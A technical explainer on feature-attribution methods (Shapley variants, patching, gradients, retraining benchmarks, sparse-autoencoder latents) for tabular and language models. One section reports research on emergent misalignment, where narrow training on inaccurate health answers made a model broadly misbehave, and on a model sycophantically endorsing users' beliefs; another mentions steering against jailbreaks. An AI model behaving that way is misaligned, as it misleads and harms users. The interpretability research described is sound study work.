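A high score on logged data doesn't show that a feature causes a model's output, and a feature with a low score may still affect it. A feature that the model ignores can score highly because it copies one that the model uses, like field B in the coin-flip example, or because the two have a common cause. Suppose a lender's model favours applicants with more years in their current job and ignores whether they have a landline. Older applicants tend to have both more years in their job and a landline, so the log shows more approvals among applicants with landlines, even though installing one wouldn't change the model's decision.

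The opposite error is harder to notice, because people rarely investigate features at the bottom of a list.

### A feature the model uses can score zero

Let s be a signal and d a disturbance that is independent of it. A model receives two inputs and subtracts one from the other:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

output = x₁ − x₂ = s

The covariance of x₂ with the output is Cov(d, s) = 0. Because d and s are independent, the true mutual information and HSIC are also zero, and a longer log won't change that. But raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1.

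This makes x₂ a suppressor variable. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues used such examples to warn brain researchers against treating a linear model's weights as a map of where the information is. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure has a baseline that changes with age, so a good model uses age to subtract that baseline.

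The weight on a suppressor can be very large. In another of their examples, one feature contains signal plus noise, the other contains only noise, and the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The best linear model gives the second feature a weight of −cσ₁/σ₂ for every unit of weight on the first. With c = 0.8 and σ₁ five times σ₂, the feature unrelated to the target gets a weight four times as large, in absolute value, as the informative one. Its correlation with the model's output is still zero, because the best weight removes the part of the first feature's noise that can be predicted from the second.

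The correlation can also have the wrong sign when a model subtracts too little of x₂. For example, the output x₁ − ½x₂ equals s + ½d. If s and d have the same variance, x₂ has a correlation of +0.45 with this output, even though raising x₂ alone lowers it.

Conditional mutual information can detect suppressors. Let s and d be independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and suppose that x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, and the model outputs Y = x₁ − x₂ = s. I(x₂; Y) is zero, but I(x₂; Y | x₁) is 0.5 bits, because half the time x₁ is 1, and only x₂ then shows whether s was 0 or 1. If a model is deterministic and the log records every feature the model receives, positive conditional mutual information between a feature and the output, given all the other features, proves that the model uses that feature. If it didn't, the other features would already determine the output. Conditional mutual information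 is hard to estimate, however, because in a log of forty-field applications, perhaps no two records agree on the other 39 fields.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about whether a feature like x₂ should receive any credit. Much of the dispute concerns how Shapley values fill in hidden features. Marginal Shapley values draw them from the whole population, while conditional Shapley values use only cases that match the visible features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data.

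The suppressor example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose s and d are both standard normal, and a patient has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The output is then 2.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output when only x₁ is known | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Expected output when only x₂ is known | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 3 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | −1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

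With x₁ alone, the marginal method fills in x₂ with its average of 0 and gets 3. The conditional method reasons that a total of 3 probably consists of 1.5 from s and 1.5 from d, and gets 1.5. Each column of Shapley values adds up to 2, but the methods disagree even about the sign for x₂. (The causal column belongs to a third position, described below.)

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values by distinguishing a property of the world from the number that a program receives. An applicant's age and the number in the age field are normally equal, but a tester can change the number without changing the applicant's age. Only the numbers cause the output, so the tester can find the effect of setting some of them by drawing the others from their usual joint distribution, which gives the marginal expectation. The tester doesn't need to know how age and income affect each other in the world.

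Their experiments add less support than this argument does. They fitted linear models to smartphone movement data and found that marginal values had smaller errors than conditional ones. But they defined the correct answer as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the comparison assumed that marginal values were correct.

Marginal Shapley values are clearly more useful than conditional ones to a rejected loan applicant. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in ranked order. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. The conditional method had given nonzero scores to features that the model didn't use but that correlated with ones it did, and changing those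 features had no effect on the prediction.

The case for conditional values is strongest when the model is used only to study the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a LASSO, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking by conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit to genes that the LASSO had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment doesn't want to miss one because the model used a correlated gene instead.

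A ranking that is faithful to one model can also change when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for correlated features. If equally accurate models can rely on either of two such features, a ranking that orders the pair faithfully for each model can't stay the same across models.

Supporters of conditional values also object that marginal values depend on unrealistic combinations of inputs. This is a serious objection to using marginal values to describe how a model normally operates, but it doesn't justify crediting a feature that the model never receives. Using data from a health survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, and it still received conditional credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They note that this could help an auditor find stand-ins for a sensitive feature that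 a developer removed, but that plain correlation analysis can do the same job.

"True to the data" is also a misleading name for conditional values when there are suppressors. The patient's x₂ received 0.25, although it has no statistical relation to the target. Haufe and colleagues list conditional SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, along with marginal SHAP, LIME, gradients and counterfactual explanations. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a feature may receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target.

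One argument for counting a feature as important only if it statistically depends on the target concerns protected attributes. Suppose a hiring model gives a large weight to sex. It may be favouring one sex, or it may be subtracting a sex-related disturbance from a test score so that its output no longer depends on sex. A large importance score doesn't distinguish these cases, and a regulator who removed the feature could make the second model less fair. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also argues for this requirement.

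A method that meets this requirement can't show an applicant that editing a suppressor field would change the decision. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a different method from a regulator. Their earlier remedy, Pattern, relates a linear model's output to one feature at a time, which amounts to computing a covariance. This score, which takes little compute, is therefore a reasonable measure of which features vary with the model's output, even though it fails as a measure of which features the model uses.

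*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes the third position in the table. It also sets features by intervention, but lets each change spread to other features as it would in the world. If x₂ is age and x₁ is blood pressure, making a patient older raises both, and the two changes cancel, so the expected output stays at 0. Raising blood pressure doesn't change age, so it has its full effect on the output. This method comes closest to what a doctor may want to know, but it needs a causal diagram of the features, which an investigator with a log usually doesn't have.

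Attribution is meant to identify what is responsible for a model's behaviour, so marginal values or direct edits should be the default. Conditional values and statistical association suit questions about the population that the records describe.

### Scores designed to describe the data

Some methods give up explaining a particular model and train new predictors to learn what the features reveal about the target. Marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), which Catav and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes the largest improvement in prediction that a feature offers when added to any set of other features:

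MCI(x) = max [ ν(S ∪ {x}) − ν(S) ], over every set S of other features

Here ν(S) is how well the best predictor can do with the features in S. Two exact copies of a feature both receive full credit, because the maximum can use a set that leaves out the other copy. But a suppressor also receives credit, since adding x₂ to x₁ provides 0.5 bits in the coin-flip version.

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, propose a method called UMFI that avoids this. To score a feature x, the investigator:

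1. Transforms the other features so that they no longer depend on x, while losing as little information about the target as possible. One way is to subtract from each feature the part that a linear regression on x predicts.
2. Trains one predictor on the transformed features and another on the transformed features plus x.
3. Takes the difference in their accuracy as the score.

In the suppressor example, removing x₂ from x₁ leaves s, which already predicts the target perfectly, so x₂ scores zero. If x has an exact copy, the transformation removes everything in the copy, so x receives full credit.

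Janssen and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data in which a pair of features was unrelated to the target but disturbed a third feature that was related to it. MCI gave the unrelated pair more than half of its total importance, and UMFI gave them about zero. They also compared the methods on data from 571 breast cancer patients, using ten genes known to be linked to the disease and forty whose values they had shuffled. Both methods found all ten linked genes, but MCI also gave positive median scores to all forty shuffled genes, while the regression version of UMFI gave zero to 39 of them. UMFI also needs far fewer predictors, and in one hour it could score about 4,000 features, compared with 19 for exact MCI. But its scores varied more between repeats, so an investigator may have to average several runs.

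For normally distributed data, and under some further assumptions, UMFI is positive exactly when a path of causes connects the feature to the target or the two have a common cause. The applicant's landline would therefore receive credit, by design. For other distributions, the score can depend on the choice of transformation. Let s and d be fair coin flips, let x₂ = d, and let x₁ record whether s and d differ. Since x₁ is independent of x₂, the investigator can leave it unchanged, and x₂ then scores 1 bit. The investigator could instead combine x₁ and x₂ to recover s, which is also independent of x₂, and x₂ would then score zero. Both transformations meet the method's formal requirements.

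UMFI doesn't examine a lender's deployed model. An investigator could use that model's outputs as the target, but in the subtraction example x₂ would still score zero even though the model uses it.

### What does an intervention measure?

Causal attribution means changing something and recording the effect on the output. To test an input, the investigator edits one field and runs the model again. To test an internal component, the investigator can use ablation, which means replacing the component's activation with zero, an average or some other neutral value.

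Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another run. Zhang and colleagues trace such tests to causal mediation analysis, which treats a component as an intermediate step between the input and the output. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model stores the identity of a landmark while it completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The behaviour is the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". With invented values, the test works as follows:

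1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and store every activation. The behaviour is 4.
2. Run it on the same sentence about the Colosseum. The behaviour is −4.
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one component with its stored Eiffel Tower activation and let the later layers recompute. The behaviour is now 2.

The patch moved the behaviour 6 of a possible 8 units, so it recovered 75% of the difference. A component whose activation correlates with the answer but has no effect on later layers would recover 0%. The result applies only to what differs between the two sentences. Both ask for a city, so a component that makes the model name a city could also recover 0%.

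The measured effect of an intervention still depends on the investigator's choices, especially the replacement value, so a reported effect is incomplete without that value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every prompt, and later layers depend on that constant. Replacing it with zero disrupts the output, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, since the average is also 5. The model depends on the neuron even though the neuron carries no information about the prompt. The replacement value also matters for input fields. If a lender's model declines anyone who earns less than $30,000, changing an applicant's income from $60,000 to the average of $45,000 has no effect, but changing it to $20,000 reverses the decision.

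Backup pathways can hide a component's role, just as two sentences that state the same fact can hide each other's. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer, each appears irrelevant until a researcher removes both. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copied a name to the output in the small language model GPT-2, and found that other heads partly took over.

Patching in the opposite direction can reveal some of these cases. If either head is sufficient, copying one head's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run restores the answer. If both heads are necessary, restoring one has no effect, while removing one has a large effect. Running both tests can distinguish the two arrangements, though larger groups of backups still require tests on combinations.

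### Testing a ranking by deletion or retraining

In a deletion test, the model's confidence may fall simply because partly blanked images are unfamiliar. To avoid this, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Under ROAR, a better ranking is one that makes accuracy fall more steeply.

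ROAR measures the information in the data more than what the original model uses, because the retrained model can learn from whatever information is left. If two fields are exact copies and the original model uses only one, deleting that field doesn't make the retrained model less accurate. A ranking that correctly put the deleted field first would therefore get a lower ROAR score.

Yet ROAR doesn't fully satisfy those who want explanations to be true to the data. In the suppressor example with coin flips, a model with both inputs is always right, while a model retrained without x₂ is right 75% of the time. ROAR therefore rewards methods that credit x₂, even though x₂ alone is unrelated to the target. Haufe and colleagues make this criticism of deletion tests in general. The criticism is reasonable if importance means a relation to the target, but a ranking of the inputs the model uses should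 include x₂.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a different fault, which affects both sides. The shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. Suppose a model has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good ranking puts the object's pixels first, so the benchmark blanks an area on that side. The retrained model can then use the position of the blank area to stay perfectly accurate, which makes a correct ranking look useless.

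Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels were deleted, and x′ the image after the deleted pixels have been filled in. Rong and colleagues split the information that the retrained model can use into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The test should measure only I(x′; C | M), the information in the remaining pixels, and not I(C; M), the information in the mask. If a reserved colour marks every deleted pixel, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so I(C; M | x′) is zero and nothing offsets the leak from the mask. In the left-or-right example, the pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit. Rong and colleagues confirmed the leak on CIFAR-10 images by training classifiers on the masks alone.

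ROAD (remove and debias) instead fills the deleted pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours, which makes the mask harder to detect. Rankings of attribution methods then depend less on whether the test removes the most or the least important pixels first. Retraining also makes little difference to the results, so ROAD omits it, which cuts one comparison from 100 minutes to 43 seconds. ROAD still gives a method a higher score for crediting suppressors, because it addresses the leak from the mask without changing how importance is defined.

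### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution score can reveal how a model responds when one feature changes. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a chosen baseline, such as a blank image or the training data. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

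The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values just outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

Suppose a user wants to decide from the score whether the model has behaviour 0 or behaviour 1, for example whether the output falls or rises as income increases. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with behaviour 0, and sensitivity is the lowest among models with behaviour 1. For every possible rule based on the score,

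specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1, so in the worst case the score is no better than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the feature x have a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model P outputs x. Model Q outputs 2x until x reaches 0.75, after which its output falls by 2 per unit of x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so by completeness both scores must be 1. But a small increase in x from its current value raises P's output and lowers Q's. The score depends on the total change in output from the baseline, while the user asked about the slope at the current value.

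The theorem therefore means that, without further knowledge of the model, a SHAP or integrated gradients score alone does not guarantee that raising a feature will raise the output, or that a feature with a score of zero has no effect. It doesn't show that such inferences are usually wrong. It also doesn't cover linear models, for which these scores give the right answer, or plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Correlation and mutual information are not complete and linear scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the suppressor example showed that they provide no such guarantee either.

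Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and users would have no way of knowing in advance which one to choose.

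They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect in one feature, with no false positives. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, so testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000.

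## How do these scores compare with gradient-based attribution?

A gradient is computed from the model instead of from a log, so it avoids both errors described in the last section. It gives zero to a field that the model ignores, however well the field correlates with the output, and it detects a suppressor that correlation misses. But a gradient measures the response to a very small change in one input, so it may poorly predict the effect of larger changes.

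### Input gradients and integrated gradients

For feature i and output f, the input gradient is

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the model that outputs x₁ − x₂, the gradients are 1 and −1. The size of a gradient depends on the feature's units. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its gradient becomes a thousand times larger, which could move income to the top of the ranking. Gradient times input removes this problem by multiplying the gradient by the feature's distance from a baseline value x′:

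sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

The score estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were set to its baseline and the gradient stayed the same. In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) enters the network as a vector of numbers called an embedding. A token's score is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between its embedding and the baseline embedding.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

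IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For a smooth model, the scores are complete, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(x′). Approximating the integral with m points on the line takes m backward passes instead of one.

### Where a straight line fails

The gradient can be almost zero at the current input even when the feature has had a large effect. Suppose a model's output is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Moving the feature x from its baseline of 0 to its current value of 6 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.998, where the curve is almost flat.

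| Estimate | Calculation | Effect of x |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.998 − 0.5 | 0.498 |
| Gradient times input, slope at x = 6 | 6 × 0.0025 | 0.015 |
| Gradient times input, slope at x = 0 | 6 × 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Average slope × 6 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | Average slope × 6 | 0.49 |

Because the output saturates, the slope at x = 6 gives 3% of the true effect, and the slope at the baseline gives three times the true effect. If a second feature adds 0.05 to the output, gradient times input at the current values ranks it above x, even though x's effect is ten times as large.

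Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of activation patching from the slope, can make the same mistake. If h is a component's activation and h′ is its value on another prompt, the estimate is

f(h′) − f(h) ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂f/∂h

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the same method as gradient times input, with the second prompt as the baseline. Kramár and colleagues found two classes of misses. The first comes from saturation in attention heads. A head divides its attention among earlier tokens, and when one token receives nearly all of it, a small change in that token's score has almost no effect. The second occurs when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so that a small error in either one is large relative to the total.

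### When does a correlation match a gradient?

Three small models show how much a score computed from logged records can differ from a gradient. In the third model, half the records have x = 0 and half have x = 6.

| Model and feature | Correlation in the log | Gradient | Effect of changing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A, where field B matches A 90% of the time; score for B | 0.8 | 0 | None |
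| Y = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d; score for x₂ | 0 | −1 | Falls by 1 per unit |
| Y = σ(x); score for x | 1 | 0.0025 at x = 6 | Falls by 0.498 if x becomes 0 |

The gradient gives the correct attribution for the first two models, but it almost misses the saturated feature because it measures the slope only on the flat part of the curve. The correlation detects that feature because the log includes records from both ends of the curve.

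For normally distributed inputs, an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein gives the exact relationship between the two scores:

Cov(xᵢ, f) = Σⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) E[∂f/∂xⱼ]

If the features are uncorrelated, only the term for feature i remains, so its covariance with the output, divided by its own variance, equals its average gradient. If the features are correlated, each feature's covariance with the output also includes terms from the other features' gradients. In the suppressor example, let s and d each have variance 1. The term for x₂ is its variance times its gradient, 1 × (−1), and the term for x₁ is its covariance with x₂ times its gradient, 1 × 1. These cancel, so x₂ has zero covariance with the output. With other distributions the identity is only a rough guide, but correlation between features remains the main reason to expect the scores and gradients to disagree.

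Averaging gradients over many cases can also hide an effect. If Y = X² and X is −1, 0 or 1, the slopes are −2, 0 and 2, which average to zero. The correlation is also zero. Averaging the absolute values of the slopes would detect the effect, and so would mutual information.

Unlike a score computed from a log, a gradient requires access to the model and an output that changes smoothly, and it describes a single input rather than a population. If a model declines everyone who earns less than $30,000, the gradient of the decision with respect to income is zero everywhere except at $30,000, even though income and the decision would be strongly related in a log. An investigator can sometimes avoid this problem by taking the gradient of the numerical output that the decision is based on.

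### Activation difference and attribution in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also use either kind of score to attribute behaviour to parts of a model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers call each direction a feature or latent and hope that it represents a single concept. To find the latents behind a behaviour, they can look for those whose activations differ most between good and bad cases, or use gradients to estimate each latent's effect.

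Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compared these approaches at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Earlier work there had studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly more generally. In that work, researchers selected the latents whose activations differed most before and after such training, then tested each one by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, or suppressing it. Because there were about 2 million latents, they could test only a short list this way.

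Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that a latent with a large activation difference need not cause the behaviour. Training can change many things at once. For example, a model trained on health answers might activate latents for medical vocabulary more strongly, even if suppressing them would leave its misaligned replies unchanged. Such latents can also fill a list of the largest differences, leaving out a latent with a smaller difference that does affect the behaviour.

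Their alternative estimates the effect of ablating each latent. Let a be the activations at one token of the prompt, ā the average activations over many prompts, and d the latent's direction. Let L be the model's loss on a particular completion, which rises as the completion becomes less likely, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to a. Replacing the projection a·d with its average ā·d changes the loss by about

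δ = −(g·d) ((a − ā)·d)

Suppose one latent's projection is 10 above average, but the loss has zero slope in that latent's direction. A second latent's projection is 3 above average, and the loss has a slope of −0.2 in its direction. Ranking by activation puts the first latent on top. Attribution gives the first latent 0 and the second 0.6, which means that removing the second would make the completion noticeably less likely.

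They average δ over the prompt's tokens for a completion that shows the behaviour, do the same for one that doesn't, and subtract the second average from the first. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical and the difference comes entirely from the gradients. Comparing activations at those tokens within this one model would give zero for every latent.

| | Emergent misalignment | Undesirable validation |
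|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained to give inaccurate health information | Sometimes endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't |
| Pairs of completions | 35 | 148 |
| Latents tested from each ranking | 100 | 100 |
| Increase in the behaviour from the strongest latent | 53% | 40% |

In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases, and it produced the behaviour more strongly than any other latent on either list. Steering with it made replies provocative and aggressive, and the texts that activated it most strongly were long political arguments.

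The steering tests provide causal evidence for these latents, but the comparison between the rankings isn't fully controlled. The attribution list came from paired completions by one model, while the activation list came from two different models. Some of attribution's advantage could therefore come from better-matched examples. Comparing activations on the same paired completions would help separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the method.

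Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. A gradient can identify a latent that would produce the behaviour if activated, even if it was inactive in the case under study, which is useful for choosing a steering direction. Attribution also requires the latent's activation to differ from its average, so it is better suited to explaining why a completion occurred. For the same reason, they recommend using completions the model wrote itself.

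### Using mutual information to describe a feature

After finding a latent, researchers usually work out what it represents by summarising the passages that activate it most strongly. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* that this method favours repeated phrases over topics, which they call frequency bias. A hundred-word passage may have only one topic, but it has about a hundred places where a pattern of wording can appear.

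The method chooses words from a fixed vocabulary instead of passages from a large body of text. It looks for the set of words of a given size that has the greatest mutual information with the knowledge the feature encodes.

A phrase can no longer fill the list just because it appears in many passages. In experiments, the resulting descriptions used more varied words and described topics more often than those from the usual methods.

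Wu and colleagues then used the descriptions to select features and adjusted their activations while the model ran. They report that this helped the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The evidence that changing a feature affects the output comes from this steering experiment rather than from the mutual information, which concerns what the feature represents. A good description doesn't guarantee that a feature will be useful for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and found only a relatively weak positive association between how interpretable their features were and how well those features steered the model.

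Researchers can also intervene first and use the result to describe a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* gives a vision-language model an empty image, activates one feature in the part of the model that processes images, and asks the model what it sees. The answer depends on how the feature affects the rest of the model, not on which images activate it.

### Gradient rankings can disagree with each other

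Gradient rankings change with the exact quantity being explained, so they are not a fixed standard for judging statistical scores. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to answers that the model OLMoE-1B-7B gave to 120 factual questions. Nguyen separately explained the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), probabilities and log-probabilities of the same generated tokens.

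| Quantities compared | Spearman correlation of prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The gradients show why. Let z_t be the logit of the chosen token t and p_t its probability. Then

∂ log p_t/∂x = ∂z_t/∂x − Σᵥ pᵥ ∂zᵥ/∂x

∂p_t/∂x = p_t · ∂ log p_t/∂x

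The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. An input that raises all the logits equally has a positive effect on z_t but no effect on log p_t, because the token gains no advantage over the other tokens. At a single point, the gradients of probability and log-probability differ only by the positive factor p_t, so they rank the inputs identically. But integrated gradients averages over many points between the baseline and the input, and p_t changes along the way. The two rankings can then differ, because probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely.

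If a mutual-information ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with a gradient-based ranking, the two would agree about as well as two versions of integrated gradients do. That correlation alone wouldn't show that the mutual-information ranking was wrong. An investigator should first choose the quantity to explain, then compute both rankings for it.

The ranking also depends on which tokens are scored. A language model writes one token at a time, using its earlier output as input for the next. Nguyen found that these earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Someone studying the prompt's influence on the answer could misread this as evidence that the question hardly mattered. Holding the earlier output fixed and scoring only the prompt changed the order of the prompt tokens, with a Spearman correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings.

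Even completeness can fail. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its expert blocks. The choice of experts can change abruptly along the path from the baseline, and gradients don't capture these jumps. In a test on 60 questions, the median gap between the total attribution and the actual change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the choice of experts constant reduced the gap to 17% with 200 steps. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in ranked order beat deleting them at random for 91% of the target tokens. These numbers come from short answers and one attribution method, so the size of the disagreement may differ elsewhere.

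### Learned masks find better subsets

Gradient methods score components one by one, but components work together. Matryoshka attribution, the method that Arora and colleagues propose, learns a ranking by testing subsets:

1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Choose a random number k and build a soft mask that mostly keeps the k highest-scoring components.
3. Replace the masked part of each activation with its value from a different prompt.
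4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the reduced model preserves the original behaviour.
5. Repeat with new values of k and new pairs of prompts.

They tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of tasks and language models. The main metric, CPR, measures the share of the original logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers that remains when only the top-ranked components are kept. This share is averaged over subsets of different sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because large subsets preserve much of the behaviour regardless of how the components are ranked.

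Arora and colleagues also measure compactness, which is how often the reduced model still prefers the correct answer, with more weight given to small subsets. The table shows validation-set averages with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately) as the components.

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
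| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Patching one component at a time | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The gap is wider for connections between components. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the next method scored 1.95. But the logit difference has no upper limit, so a subset can score above 1 by exaggerating the model's preference instead of reproducing it. Matryoshka attribution trains its ranking to increase this difference, which gives it an advantage on CPR. On compactness, its lead over integrated gradients almost disappears. For connections, a gradient method that samples random points on the path even beat the standard version, averaging 0.94 against 0.83.

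Patching each component exactly didn't produce the best ranking either, despite taking by far the most passes. Testing components one at a time can't show how each behaves once many others are missing.

The size of the components also affects how well gradient times input works. On eight grammar and arithmetic tasks with one Llama model, its average CPR was 0.66 for heads and blocks, compared with 1.14 for integrated gradients. For individual neurons, the two methods were nearly equal, at 1.49 and 1.47 respectively. Replacing a whole block changes far more than replacing a neuron, which would explain why a straight-line estimate works better for neurons.

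### Which score to compute first

A statistical score is a sensible first screen when an auditor has only logs, or when the question is about a whole population. It is also useful when the behaviour is measured by something with no usable gradient, such as a human reviewer's rating of a complete reply.

Measuring activation differences in internal features already requires access to the model's internals and running it on the relevant prompts, so computing a gradient as well often adds little. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so adding attribution roughly triples the total, while ablating 2 million latents separately would take 2 million more runs per prompt. The backward pass is usually worth running for a researcher who wants to know what drives a behaviour.

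The activation differences are still worth keeping. A latent with a large difference and almost no attribution may be irrelevant, or it may matter but sit at a point where the gradient is close to zero. Integrated gradients can help distinguish these cases, and ablating a few such latents tests the answer directly.

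## How well did a mutual-information score rank a language model's inputs?

Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2026), in *What's on My Network?*, asked language models to name the vendor of cameras, smart speakers and other devices on home networks. They ranked the input fields with a score based on mutual information, and later removed and falsified the same fields one at a time, so we can compare a ranking that takes little compute with the results of interventions.

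Their data came from IoT Inspector, a program that volunteers run to monitor their home networks, and included about 216,000 device profiles. Six text fields describe a device:

- The manufacturer field names the company that owns the first part of the device's hardware address. This is often a chip maker, such as Espressif, instead of the brand on the box.
- The contacted hostnames are the internet domains that the device connects to, such as ring.com.
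- The DHCP hostname is the name that the device gives when it joins the network.
- Network-discovery data is what the device broadcasts to others on the same network.
- The user agent is the text with which the device's software identifies itself to websites.
- The user label is whatever the volunteer typed, such as "Nest Cam".

More than half the devices had no user label, and many of the existing labels were inconsistent. Mahmood and colleagues therefore had three models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) guess the vendor from each field separately. They combined the guesses by vote, giving more weight to higher-scoring fields when the guesses conflicted. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the resulting labels.

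### The formula

Mahmood and colleagues call their score Proxy CMI, short for proxy conditional mutual information. For a field X and the model's vendor label Y, it is

Proxy CMI(X; Y) = ½ Stability(X) + ½ AMI(X; Y)

Stability(X) = 1 − H(Y | X) / log₂ K

K is the number of different vendor labels, so log₂ K is the highest entropy the labels could have. Stability is 1 if devices with the same value of the field always get the same label. AMI is adjusted mutual information, computed with the larger of the entropies H(X) and H(Y) in the denominator instead of their average.

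Anyone who repeats the calculation needs to check which entropy the score is divided by. Scikit-learn used the larger of the two entropies by default until version 0.22, when it switched to their average, according to scikit-learn's *adjusted_mutual_info_score*. The change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the labels have an entropy of 2 bits and the log is long enough that the correction for chance is negligible. One field has an entropy of 2 bits and shares 1 bit with the labels, while another has an entropy of 4 bits and shares 1.8. The first field scores higher with the larger entropy, 0.50 to 0.45, but the second scores higher with the average, 0.60 to 0.50.

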